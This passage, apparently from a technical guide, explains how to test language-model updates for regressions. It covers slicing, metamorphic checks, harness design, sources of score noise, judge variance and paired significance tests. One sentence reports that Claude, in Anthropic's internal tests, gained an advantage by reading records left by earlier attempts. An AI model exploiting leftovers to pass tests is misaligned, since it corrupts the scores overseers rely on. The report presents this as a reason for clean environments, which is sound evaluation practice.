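They also tested whether the method helps people find faults. Eighteen participants with experience in language processing, split into three equal groups, had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 serious bugs. Those who received the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5. The third group also received templates, which raised the number of cases per test from five to 198, but found only 6.2 serious bugs, a difference well within the spread between participants. In this small study, deciding what to test mattered more than generating many cases. In a separate five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service found many previously unknown bugs in a product it already tested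 extensively.

### Why slices are the unit

CheckList reports a failure rate for each test, so each test measures a small slice, or subset, of cases. Ma and colleagues argued for testing hosted language models by slice because of where the negative flips fell, meaning the answers that were correct before an update and wrong after it. Besides online comments, they gave the five OpenAI models 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, using four prompts. When an update raised overall accuracy, it still broke at least one correct answer 87.9% of the time, so tests on single cases would fail after most improvements.

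The flips were also concentrated in certain kinds of discussion, which an overall average would have hidden. In the GitHub data, 90% of them fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Among the toxic discussions, those about politics made up 25.7% of the cases and those attacking someone's code made up 21.6%, but each accounted for 33.3% of the flips.

Ma and colleagues examined whether testers could focus on the cases where a model is unsure. They ran each input 20 times with some randomness and measured how much the answers varied. Flipped cases were more uncertain on average, but in 63.8% of them the model had given the same answer all 20 times, so testing only the uncertain cases would have missed most of the flips.

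The evidence for particular slices is limited because there were only 74 toxic discussions, with about 19 in the politics slice and 16 in the code slice. The slices were available only because earlier researchers had tagged the discussions by topic, target and severity, and most datasets have no such tags.

### Choosing which slices to rerun

*CASPER* divides a test suite into slices without using tags, then predicts which slices a change has damaged so that a team with limited time can rerun those first. The paper tests this method on a software-repair agent, using 500 bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

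The first stage uses the version already in service:

1. The agent attempts all 500 cases, and the harness stores its logs.
2. A program computes ten measures of behavior from each log, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how closely the agent followed its instructed plan.
3. A search algorithm tries many ways of dividing the cases into slices, with between five and 19 cases in each. It favors slices whose cases mostly succeed or mostly fail together and whose logs look alike.
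4. A statistical model learns to predict success from the ten measures.

The second stage follows a change to the model or the prompt:

1. The new version attempts one to four representative cases from each slice.
2. For each slice, two classifiers use the change in failure rate on those cases, and the share of the slice they represent, to estimate whether the slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. The classifiers learn from earlier updates with known results.
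3. *CASPER* lists the slices predicted to be worse first. Within each group, it puts first the slices whose predicted chance of success moved most.

Within a *CASPER* slice, 97% to 98% of the cases had the same outcome on the old version, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. The difference is largely because *CASPER* uses those outcomes to form the slices, which the clustering methods did not do.

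The ranking is a fairer test. For two model changes and two prompt changes, the developers measured the share of worsened slices a team would have found at each point down the list, then averaged those shares over the whole list. A random order scored 0.40 to 0.45. *CASPER* scored 0.47 to 0.54 after rerunning one case per slice and 0.58 to 0.61 after rerunning four. A perfect order would score about 0.75, because half of the slices in each trial had worsened.

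These gains are real, but they require many runs. With 52 slices, rerunning four cases from each takes 208 runs, over 40% of the full suite, before the team has a ranking to act on. The scores are also probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best of 12 variants of the method, chosen by its results on the same update. In addition, the developers counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all. In a slice of five, one extra failure is enough, and it could be noise. One prompt change raised the agent's success rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, yet 12 of its 60 slices counted as worse.

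All the evidence concerns software repair. A customer-service company would need new measures of behavior. One of the ten existing measures compares the agent's edits with a known correct repair, and it has no obvious equivalent for a conversation. The company would also need full results from several past updates to train the classifiers. For a suite of 1,000 short requests, rerunning the whole suite may well be simpler.

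### A release check built from metamorphic relations

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a complete framework for testing text classifiers. The framework alters labeled examples according to ten metamorphic relations, including extra spaces, changed capitals, typos and inserted negations. It makes these changes by fixed rules, so the same examples always produce the same tests. It then discards invalid pairs of original and altered examples, logs the reason, and stores the rest as a frozen suite.

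When a new version arrives, *Alteron* runs it on the suite and retrieves the stored results of the version in use. It keeps only the original examples that both versions classify correctly. On those, it calculates how often each version satisfies each relation:

change in pass rate = new version's pass rate − old version's pass rate

*Alteron* flags a regression if the pass rate falls by more than a set threshold. A label on each relation specifies whether a flag should block the release or only produce a warning. The program compares only shared correct answers to distinguish a loss of robustness from an ordinary loss of accuracy, which it reports separately.

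Hossain and colleagues tested four successive versions of a classifier from the BERT family. They retrained the first version to make the second, distilled the second (trained a smaller model to imitate it) to make the third, and quantized the third (stored its weights in eight bits) to make the fourth. The tests covered nine combinations of dataset and relation type, with 81 comparisons in total. *Alteron* flagged 16 regressions, 11 of which blocked a release. Distillation caused the most flags and quantization caused one, so distillation must have caused at least eight.

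Every flag came from the general relations about spaces, capitals and typos. In the clearest case, retraining raised accuracy on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, from 46.5% to 72.6%. But on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when spaces were added fell from 69.1% to 44.7%. With that many examples, the drop is too large to be chance. The new version is much better on clean text, so whether the drop should block a release depends on how often real inputs contain stray spaces.

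The smaller flags are harder to interpret because a fixed threshold ignores the number of examples in each comparison. If two equally good versions each pass a relation 90% of the time on 200 examples, chance alone would produce an apparent drop of five points or more about once in 20 comparisons, or about four times in 81. With 7,513 examples, such a drop would almost never happen by chance. A fixed threshold also does not separate trivial losses from serious ones. The sentiment relations, which include inserted negations, fell by up to 4.8 points without raising a flag, and a loss in handling negation could matter more to users than a larger loss in handling capitals. The 16 flags are therefore best treated as places to investigate.

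### How a harness represents a case, a run and a score

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness for testing language models and agents, builds each test from a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

Each sample in the dataset has an input, a target and optional metadata. The target is either the correct answer or guidance for grading. For the customer-service model, the input would be the customer's message, the target could be "refund of $40, identity checked first", and the metadata could record the language and type of request, so that the team can later calculate a score for each.

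The solver produces the answer. It may be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns, and it can run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes do no harm. The scorer compares the output with the target and returns a score, which has a value and can also include the extracted answer and an explanation. The scorer also specifies how to combine these values, for instance as an average accuracy with its standard error.

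In *Inspect*'s standard scorer for facts, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another model. A team that kept this default in regression testing would change the judge every time it changed the model version.

The settings of a run also affect the result. The UK AI Security Institute lets testers set how many times each sample runs and limit the messages, tokens (pieces of text), time and money a sample may use. If a new version of a model reasons for longer, a strict time limit could turn correct answers into failures, so the limits should match those in the product and stay the same for the old and new versions.

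A test suite also needs a rule for handling errors. A server crash halfway through a case is not evidence that the model answers badly. If 20 of the company's 1,000 cases crashed and the harness counted them as failures, the score could fall by two points, more than the 1.8-point drop under investigation. Testers using *Inspect* can retry failed runs and set how many errors to tolerate before the whole evaluation fails. A safe comparison includes only cases that both versions completed.

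Anthropic adds that every attempt should start from a clean environment. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading records that earlier attempts had left in the code's version history. Leftover files can also make several attempts fail for the same reason, so those attempts no longer count as separate evidence.

### Keeping a suite useful

A test suite becomes outdated as products gain features, customers ask new questions, and models learn to pass cases that were once difficult. A practical arrangement is to keep a core set of cases that rarely changes, so that scores stay comparable over time, and a rotating set of recent requests and failures.

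New cases have no stored results, so the team must run both the old and new versions of the model on them. If the model is rented, the team can do this only until the provider withdraws the old version. OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models in the study by Ma and colleagues for withdrawal the following year.

Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should begin with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should pass nearly every time. Once models reliably pass a capability test, it can move to the regression suite to check that they can still do the task. Each run then costs money and rarely reveals anything, so a team may reasonably retire the test or run it less often. Tests that guard against serious harm, such as paying the wrong customer, are worth keeping even if every version passes them.

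Retiring cases also changes the score. Suppose the customer-service company removes 300 cases that both of its versions passed. The old version's score falls from 80.0% to 71.4% and the new version's from 78.2% to 68.9%. The gap is still 18 cases, but it has grown from 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points. A release gate that allowed a fall of two points would now block an update it would have passed before. After any change to the suite, the team needs to recalculate the baseline and reconsider its limits.

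The arrangement that worked best at Anthropic was to have a dedicated team own the shared software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the test cases.

In regulated industries, a company may have to justify the tests in its suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* starts from six kinds of risk and assigns tests to each.

| Risk | Main tests |
|---|---|
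| Factual errors and omissions | Questions paired with facts that experts say the answer must contain |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the system should refuse or redirect |
| Loss of privacy or security | Attempts to extract invented names and record numbers planted in the system's documents |
| Bias | Pairs of prompts that differ only in an attribute such as age or gender |
| Instability after a change | The frozen suite, rerun and compared with earlier results |
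| Deliberate misuse | Successful attacks by testers, saved as repeatable cases |

The frozen suite draws its most valuable cases from the other tests. When it runs again, the harness checks whether the new answers break any requirement, for example by omitting a fact or refusing less firmly, and ignores harmless changes in wording. A new model provider might require the full suite and new attacks on the system, while a small edit to a prompt might need only the relevant cases. The list of requests the model should refuse needs regular additions because models and their users change.

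The framework depends heavily on experts, who must write the required facts, define forbidden topics and judge borderline answers. It came from work on an assistant for a clinical research platform, and nobody has yet compared its effect on defects or incidents across several organizations. It sets no pass marks, so each company must decide, for example, how many weakened refusals should stop a release.

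## Why scores vary when nothing has changed

If the old customer-service model were rerun with nothing changed, it would probably not score exactly 80.0% again, and a different set of 1,000 requests would have given yet another score. The table lists the main sources of this variation. Enlarging the suite or repeating the runs reduces only some of them.

| Source of variation | Shrinks with more cases? | Shrinks with more runs of the same cases? | What else reduces it |
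|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases the team chose | Yes | No | Comparing two versions on the same cases |
| The model's random sampling | Yes | Yes | Less random settings, in part |
| Rounding and batching on the server | Mostly | Mostly | More precise arithmetic |
| The judge model and its prompt | Mostly not | Mostly not | Several judges and wordings |
| Time and memory limits | No | No | Looser limits |
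| The random seed of a training run | No | No | Several training runs |

### Cases and repeated runs

Suppose a suite has n cases and the model attempts each one K times. The model's chance of success differs from case to case, and the between-case variance measures how much. The within-case variance measures how much the verdict on a single case changes between runs. For a pass-or-fail verdict it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), averaged over the cases, where pᵢ is the chance of success on case i. Then

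variance of the score = (between-case variance + within-case variance / K) / n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the version would get on an unlimited supply of similar cases.

Suppose a test has 200 cases, a between-case variance of 0.10 and a within-case variance of 0.15. With one run per case, the variance of the mean score is 0.25 / 200, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Ten runs per case reduce the standard error to 2.4 points. More runs can't reduce it below 2.2 points, because rerunning the same 200 cases provides no information about the cases the team left out.

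Adding new cases, when a team can get them, is therefore a better use of money than repeating the old ones. One run of 2,000 cases costs about as much as ten runs of 200 and would give a standard error of 1.1 points. The new cases must be independent, though. If the 200 cases were 20 templates with ten near-identical sentences each, the between-case variance would shrink only with the number of templates, and the standard error for one run could be as high as 7.6 points.

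If a team only wants to know how the version does on these 200 cases, for example because they cover every procedure in a manual, it can ignore the between-case variance. The standard error is then 2.7 points with one run and 0.9 with ten.

Within-case variance also creates negative flips between two runs of the same version. The runs disagree on case i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the old customer-service model had a within-case variance of only 0.02, two runs over its 1,000 cases would disagree on about 40 of them, and about 20 of those would look like negative flips.

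### How much the model's own sampling matters

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures sampling noise on *SWE-bench Verified*, the set of 500 software-repair tasks used to test CASPER. It covers 60,000 attempts, from ten full runs for each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings. Although nothing changed between the ten runs of each combination, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to a within-case variance of about 0.11, so the 0.15 in the example above is realistic for an agent.

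On a single task, scores can vary more between identical runs than between the systems a team is comparing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent software and model 52 times, and scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. For a typical pairing, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, while the averages of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of one another. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

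*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares sampling noise with noise from the choice of questions. It uses millions of recorded answers and covers every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For each pair, Wang takes the difference between the two models' scores on every question, then splits the variance of that difference into a part due to sampling and a part due to the choice of questions. Taking differences removes the difficulty that both models share, and the paired tests used to compare versions rely on the same idea.

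Sampling usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. It was about a sixth in an experiment on SWE-bench Verified with two models trained from the same starting point, which is close to a company comparing two versions of a model.

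Repeated runs therefore help more in comparing versions than in estimating a single score. In the 200-case example, ten runs removed only about a third of the standard error, because much of it came from differences in difficulty between cases. Most of those differences cancel out in a comparison. With the one-sixth ratio, 36 runs per case would cut the standard error to about a quarter, so a team could detect a loss about a quarter as large.

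On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% test of significance if an analyst treats their scores as unrelated. Either comparing their answers problem by problem or averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

Wang also gives a rule for judging published results that come from one answer per question. The standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is their accuracy and n is the number of questions. For 500 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points.

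Making a model less random is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated runs. Wang found that lowering the randomness setting on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, reduced sampling noise but increased noise from the choice of questions, so the total stayed about the same. A less random model gives the same answer on most reruns, which makes its score look stable, but the score still depends on which questions the tester picked.

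Averaging enough runs makes even a difference between 60% and 61% statistically significant, so the team still has to decide whether one point matters. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, and the balance may differ for tests of tone or helpfulness.

A team can estimate both variances from its own records. To estimate the within-case variance, it calculates the variance of each case's scores across runs, then averages the results. Many testers instead run the whole suite a few times and take the standard deviation of the total scores, which wastes information. In Wang's simulated example with 100 cases and five runs, the per-case estimate had about one five-hundredth of the variance of the total-score estimate. To estimate the between-case variance, the team calculates the variance of the cases' average scores and subtracts the within-case variance divided by K, the number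 of runs per case, because an average over a few runs still contains sampling noise.

### Variation that remains at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. But Ma and colleagues noted that the output can still vary.

The cause is rounding combined with shared servers. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A different order gives slightly different rounding errors. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such an error can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. In a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the main reason hosted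 models give inconsistent output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the sampling.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model ran at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. In one example, "know" was a more probable next word than "have" on one set-up (49.75% against 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more probable on another (46.65% against 46.64%).

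The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit one.

| Model | AIME'24 (30 problems), BF16 | MATH500 (500 problems), BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
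| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives a small error more time to grow. The nine-point figure that other papers often quote comes from a test with only 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 points. On 500 problems, the effect was about one point. Rounding errors mostly change answers case by case, so their effect on the average shrinks as the suite grows, much as the effect of random sampling does.

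Agents' scores are more exposed to this variation because their runs are longer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, scores still had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points between runs at temperature zero. On one task, two runs of the same agent were identical for 93 tokens before one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

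Testing at temperature zero can also give a misleading estimate of how the product performs in use. One agent in that study solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. If customers use a model at the recommended temperature, the company should test it at that temperature and average over several runs.

Engineers who run the model themselves can remove most of the remaining variation. FP32 arithmetic nearly eliminates it, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the result. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but the first version reduced the server's throughput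 by about 61.5%.

A company that rents its model usually has neither option. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical agents, found that setting the temperature to zero removed all measured instability from three of four models run locally, but not from a hosted one. On a hosted service, the batches depend on other customers' requests. Some providers also do not let users set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's service rejects the setting for its reasoning models, while the intermediary OpenRouter accepts the same request but the setting has no effect. A tester using OpenRouter could therefore record a temperature of zero for a test that did not run at that setting.

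### The judge model and its prompt

The same judge usually scores every case, so its errors do not average out in the way that sampling noise does. A lenient judge is lenient on all 1,000 cases and would be lenient on 1,000 more. To account for this, the formula needs another term, where M is the number of judges:

variance of the score = (between-case variance + within-case variance / K) / n + judge variance / M

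Suppose that judges' average scores differ with a standard deviation of two points. Including this variation raises the standard error for one run of the 200 cases from 3.5 to 4.1 points. With 20,000 cases, the standard error would still be 2.0 points, because adding cases does not reduce the variation between judges. Averaging the scores of three judges would then reduce the standard error to 1.2 points.

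*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated these terms with a fuller model that also allows for prompt wording and for judges that are strict on some cases and lenient on others. In one application, three judge models scored 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots' replies are safe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats.

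Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. Differences between answers within a hazard category contributed 20.8%. Wording had almost no effect common to all judges, and scores barely varied between repeated runs.

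Ordinary standard errors reflect only the spread of scores across cases, so they leave out variation from the judge and the prompt. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, they were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

A larger test can make a score's confidence interval less reliable. Messing had three judges score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot replies is better, using five prompt wordings. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on a single judge and wording came close to this with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around one judge's opinion.

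How much the prompt matters depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Messing also tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. A large prompt effect may therefore come from a fault in reading the answers, which the team can fix without running more prompts.

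Whether judge variation counts as error also depends on the claim. Messing's correction is for conclusions that should hold with other judges and prompts. A company comparing two versions with one fixed judge needs less correction, because a lenient judge raises both scores. But a judge may score one version higher for its style, such as longer replies. This skews the comparison, and Messing's method does not capture it. When a release depends on scores from a judge model, it is sensible to check the result with a second judge.

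Reducing the error in scores need not be extremely expensive. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three judges and three wordings on the safety test cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

### Time limits, memory limits and crashes

An agent's test score depends partly on the computer the test runs on. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, limits each task's time, memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores on version 2.0 differed by six points between the most and least generous set-ups. For comparison, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the top three entries on the next version's leaderboard at 87.4%, 83.8% and 83.2%, a spread of 4.2 points.

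According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the experiment, increasing resources up to about three times the specified amount mainly prevents failures unrelated to the agent's ability. Increases beyond that let agents solve problems they could not solve before. In Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues' *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing the time and memory limits raised scores by roughly 5% to 10% across models.

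Time limits can also distort comparisons. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. One agent program scored lower than another mostly because it was slower. With GPT 5.4, it trailed by 20 points under the standard limit, and a longer limit closed the gap. With the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the longer limit cut the gap from 30 points to five.

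Adding cases does not solve this, since the same limits apply to every case. Terminal-Bench's maintainers instead ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 allows eight hours per task, and leading models rarely run out of time. The maintainers also rerun all the tests after any change in an agent's resources, which is a good rule for a company's own suite. An old baseline is not comparable with a new score if someone has since moved the tests to a faster machine.

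Random crashes are easier to handle because they affect individual runs, but testers disagree on how to count them. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, including those caused by infrastructure, because leaving runs out could inflate the score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up programs, replaces interrupted runs. To obtain 768 scored runs for eight agents, it discarded 215 that ended in failed calls to the model and 108 that the infrastructure canceled. It still counted running out of time or memory as the agent's failure. For a regression test, replacing interrupted runs is usually better, but the number discarded belongs in the report too, in case the new version is causing the crashes.

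### The random seed of a training run

A training seed affects all of a model's weights, so it can shift the results on many cases together. Testing one trained model on more cases measures that model more precisely, but gives no information about how a model trained with a different seed would have scored. Wang compared models that differed only in their seed. On the question-answering benchmark NQ, they differed significantly more often than chance would produce, while on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they did so less often.

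The size of the effect varies with the type of model. Changing only the seed gave Srivastava and colleagues' credit-risk models a flip rate of 5.5%. In the flight-delay experiment, retraining a finished program from the same code changed its score by only about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth of the variation between agent runs.

Variation between training seeds matters when a team is choosing how to train. To find out whether new training data improve the model, the team should train several models with the data and several without, because a gain seen in a single run could be due to the seed. When the team is deciding whether to release a model it has already trained, the seed is no longer a source of noise, because customers will use exactly those weights.

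## Deciding whether a new version is worse

The customer-service model scored 80.0% before the update and 78.2% after it, with 40 negative flips and 22 gains. A team could judge the drop by comparing it with the noise in the two averages. If each version had answered its own random set of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.800 × 0.200 / 1,000 + 0.782 × 0.218 / 1,000) = 1.8 percentage points.

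The drop is also 1.8 points, or about one standard error. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a third of the time, so on this calculation the company has little evidence that the new version is worse. But the calculation ignores the fact that both versions answered the same cases.

### Testing the cases that changed

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results in 1947. It uses only the cases on which the two versions differ. If the versions are equally good, a changed case is as likely to be a gain as a negative flip, so the 62 changed cases should behave like tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 40 or more heads in 62 tosses is 1.5%, or 3.0% if the team also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. Both figures are below the usual 5% threshold, so the drop is statistically significant. This calculation is the exact form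 of McNemar's test because it takes the probability directly from the coin-toss (binomial) distribution.

The two calculations disagree because most of the noise in the first came from the possibility that one version had drawn easier cases. With shared cases that cannot happen. If b is the number of negative flips, c the number of gains and n the number of cases, the standard error of the paired difference is

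√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(62 − 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.79 percentage points.

The drop is 2.3 times this standard error, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss is 0.3 to 3.3 points. Random variation between runs also causes flips, but about equally in both directions, so it adds noise without creating an apparent loss.

In this example, pairing is as useful as having 5.4 times as many cases. The benefit depends on how closely the two versions agree. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as a paired one. Successive versions of one product usually have more in common than two models on a leaderboard, so a company can often expect a larger benefit, provided it has stored the verdict on every case.

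### Small losses in compressed models

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler and colleagues used the exact test to check whether compression and other serving changes had damaged a model. They chose the one-sided version, which tests only for a decline, because an engineer checking a compressed model wants to know whether it got worse.

Their test suite contained six benchmarks of very different sizes, so they combined the results in three ways:

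- The pooled test adds up the negative flips and gains from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large suite. It works best when a loss is spread across the benchmarks.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its noise, then simulates how large the worst drop would be by chance. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
- Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. It performed fairly well in both situations.

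The method flags a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 5%. In theory this allows a false alarm rate of up to 15%, though the rate in simulations was usually lower.

The table shows some of their results, based on 25,282 questions for the smaller model and 20,282 for the larger. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Model and change | Questions that flipped either way | Accuracy lost (points) | Pooled p-value |
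|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rerun unchanged | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different chip | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit number format | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The two 8-bit versions of the smaller model changed almost the same number of answers, but only one lost accuracy. In that version, 1,241 answers went from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right, compared with 1,095 and 1,106 in the other. A high flip rate alone therefore does not show a regression, although each flip may still matter to someone who relied on the old answer.

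The smallest loss that the pooled test detected was 0.29 points. A version with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, but it also counts as degraded under the any-of-three rule because it had 17 negative flips and four gains on the science benchmark GPQA. That result is weaker evidence, because a false alarm or two would not be surprising with three tests on each of 17 variants.

A significant result does not identify the cause. The 4-bit version of the 70B model fell from 57% to 18%, but the drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked it with different serving software. This pointed to a bug in the original software rather than severe damage from compression.

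Since unchanged cases contribute nothing to the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on the MMLU-Pro exam and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the exam but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Removing cases this way is riskier for other updates, because most of the flips that Ma and colleagues found were on cases the old model had always answered the same way, which a trimmed suite would miss.

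### How small a loss a suite can detect

Much current practice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a test suite as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting standard errors, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance whether a suite is large enough for the intended comparison.

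That last step is a power calculation. Power is the probability that a test detects a real loss of a given size, and the minimum detectable change is the loss it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided 5% test, Miller gives

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_old / K + σ²_new / K) / n).

Here ω² measures how much the real difference between the versions varies from case to case, σ² is each version's within-case variance, and K is the number of runs per case. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With one run per case and pass-or-fail scores, the sum in the brackets is roughly the share of cases that change, which gives a shorter formula:

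minimum detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(share of changed cases / n).

In the customer-service example, 6.2% of the 1,000 cases changed, so the minimum detectable change is 2.2 points. The company found a significant drop of 1.8 points, which is possible because the suite sometimes detects smaller losses. It would detect a true loss of 1.8 points about six times in ten, and a one-point loss about one time in four. To detect a one-point loss 80% of the time, the company would need about 4,900 cases, or about 3,800 with a one-sided test.

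The same suite can be more sensitive to one update than to another, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. With 1,000 cases, a suite can detect a loss as small as 1.3 points if a small prompt edit changes 2% of the verdicts, but only losses of 3.4 points or more if a replacement model changes 15% of them. A team doesn't know what share of verdicts will change before the test, but it can estimate this from an earlier update of the same kind.

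Running each question several times also helps detect smaller changes when a model's answers vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Related cases and small suites

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the customer-service suite consists of 500 messages, each included twice with slightly different wording, and both copies flip together. The 40 negative flips and 22 gains then come from only 20 and 11 separate messages. The chance of 20 or more heads in 31 tosses of a fair coin is 7.5%, so the drop is no longer significant.

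To deal with groups of related cases, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each case, let d be the new score minus the old one, less the average of that difference over the suite. Then

clustered standard error = √(sum over groups of (sum of d within the group)²) / n.

If the changes within a group tend to go the same way, their sum is large, and squaring it raises the standard error. If they are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Miller measured the effect on single scores of Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was almost twice as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into ten languages, and only a tenth larger on the reading test RACE-H.

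Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialized suites are too small for this approximation. If a model passes all 20 cases in a suite, the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's pass rate. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, gives 84% to 100%.

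Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small test suites with known true accuracies. With 100 independent cases, intervals labeled 95% contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller suites did worse. Clustered standard errors did not fix this in small suites with related questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed results many times, also did poorly. They recommend Wilson intervals for a single score and Bayesian intervals for paired or clustered comparisons. A Bayesian interval combines the data with a starting assumption, in their case that every accuracy is equally likely.

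The standard formulas have a modest error at 100 cases and work with thousands. The exact McNemar test does not use a bell-curve approximation, so a small suite does not inflate its false alarm rate. The confidence interval around the loss is less reliable, particularly on a slice with few changed cases.

### When "no significant drop" means little

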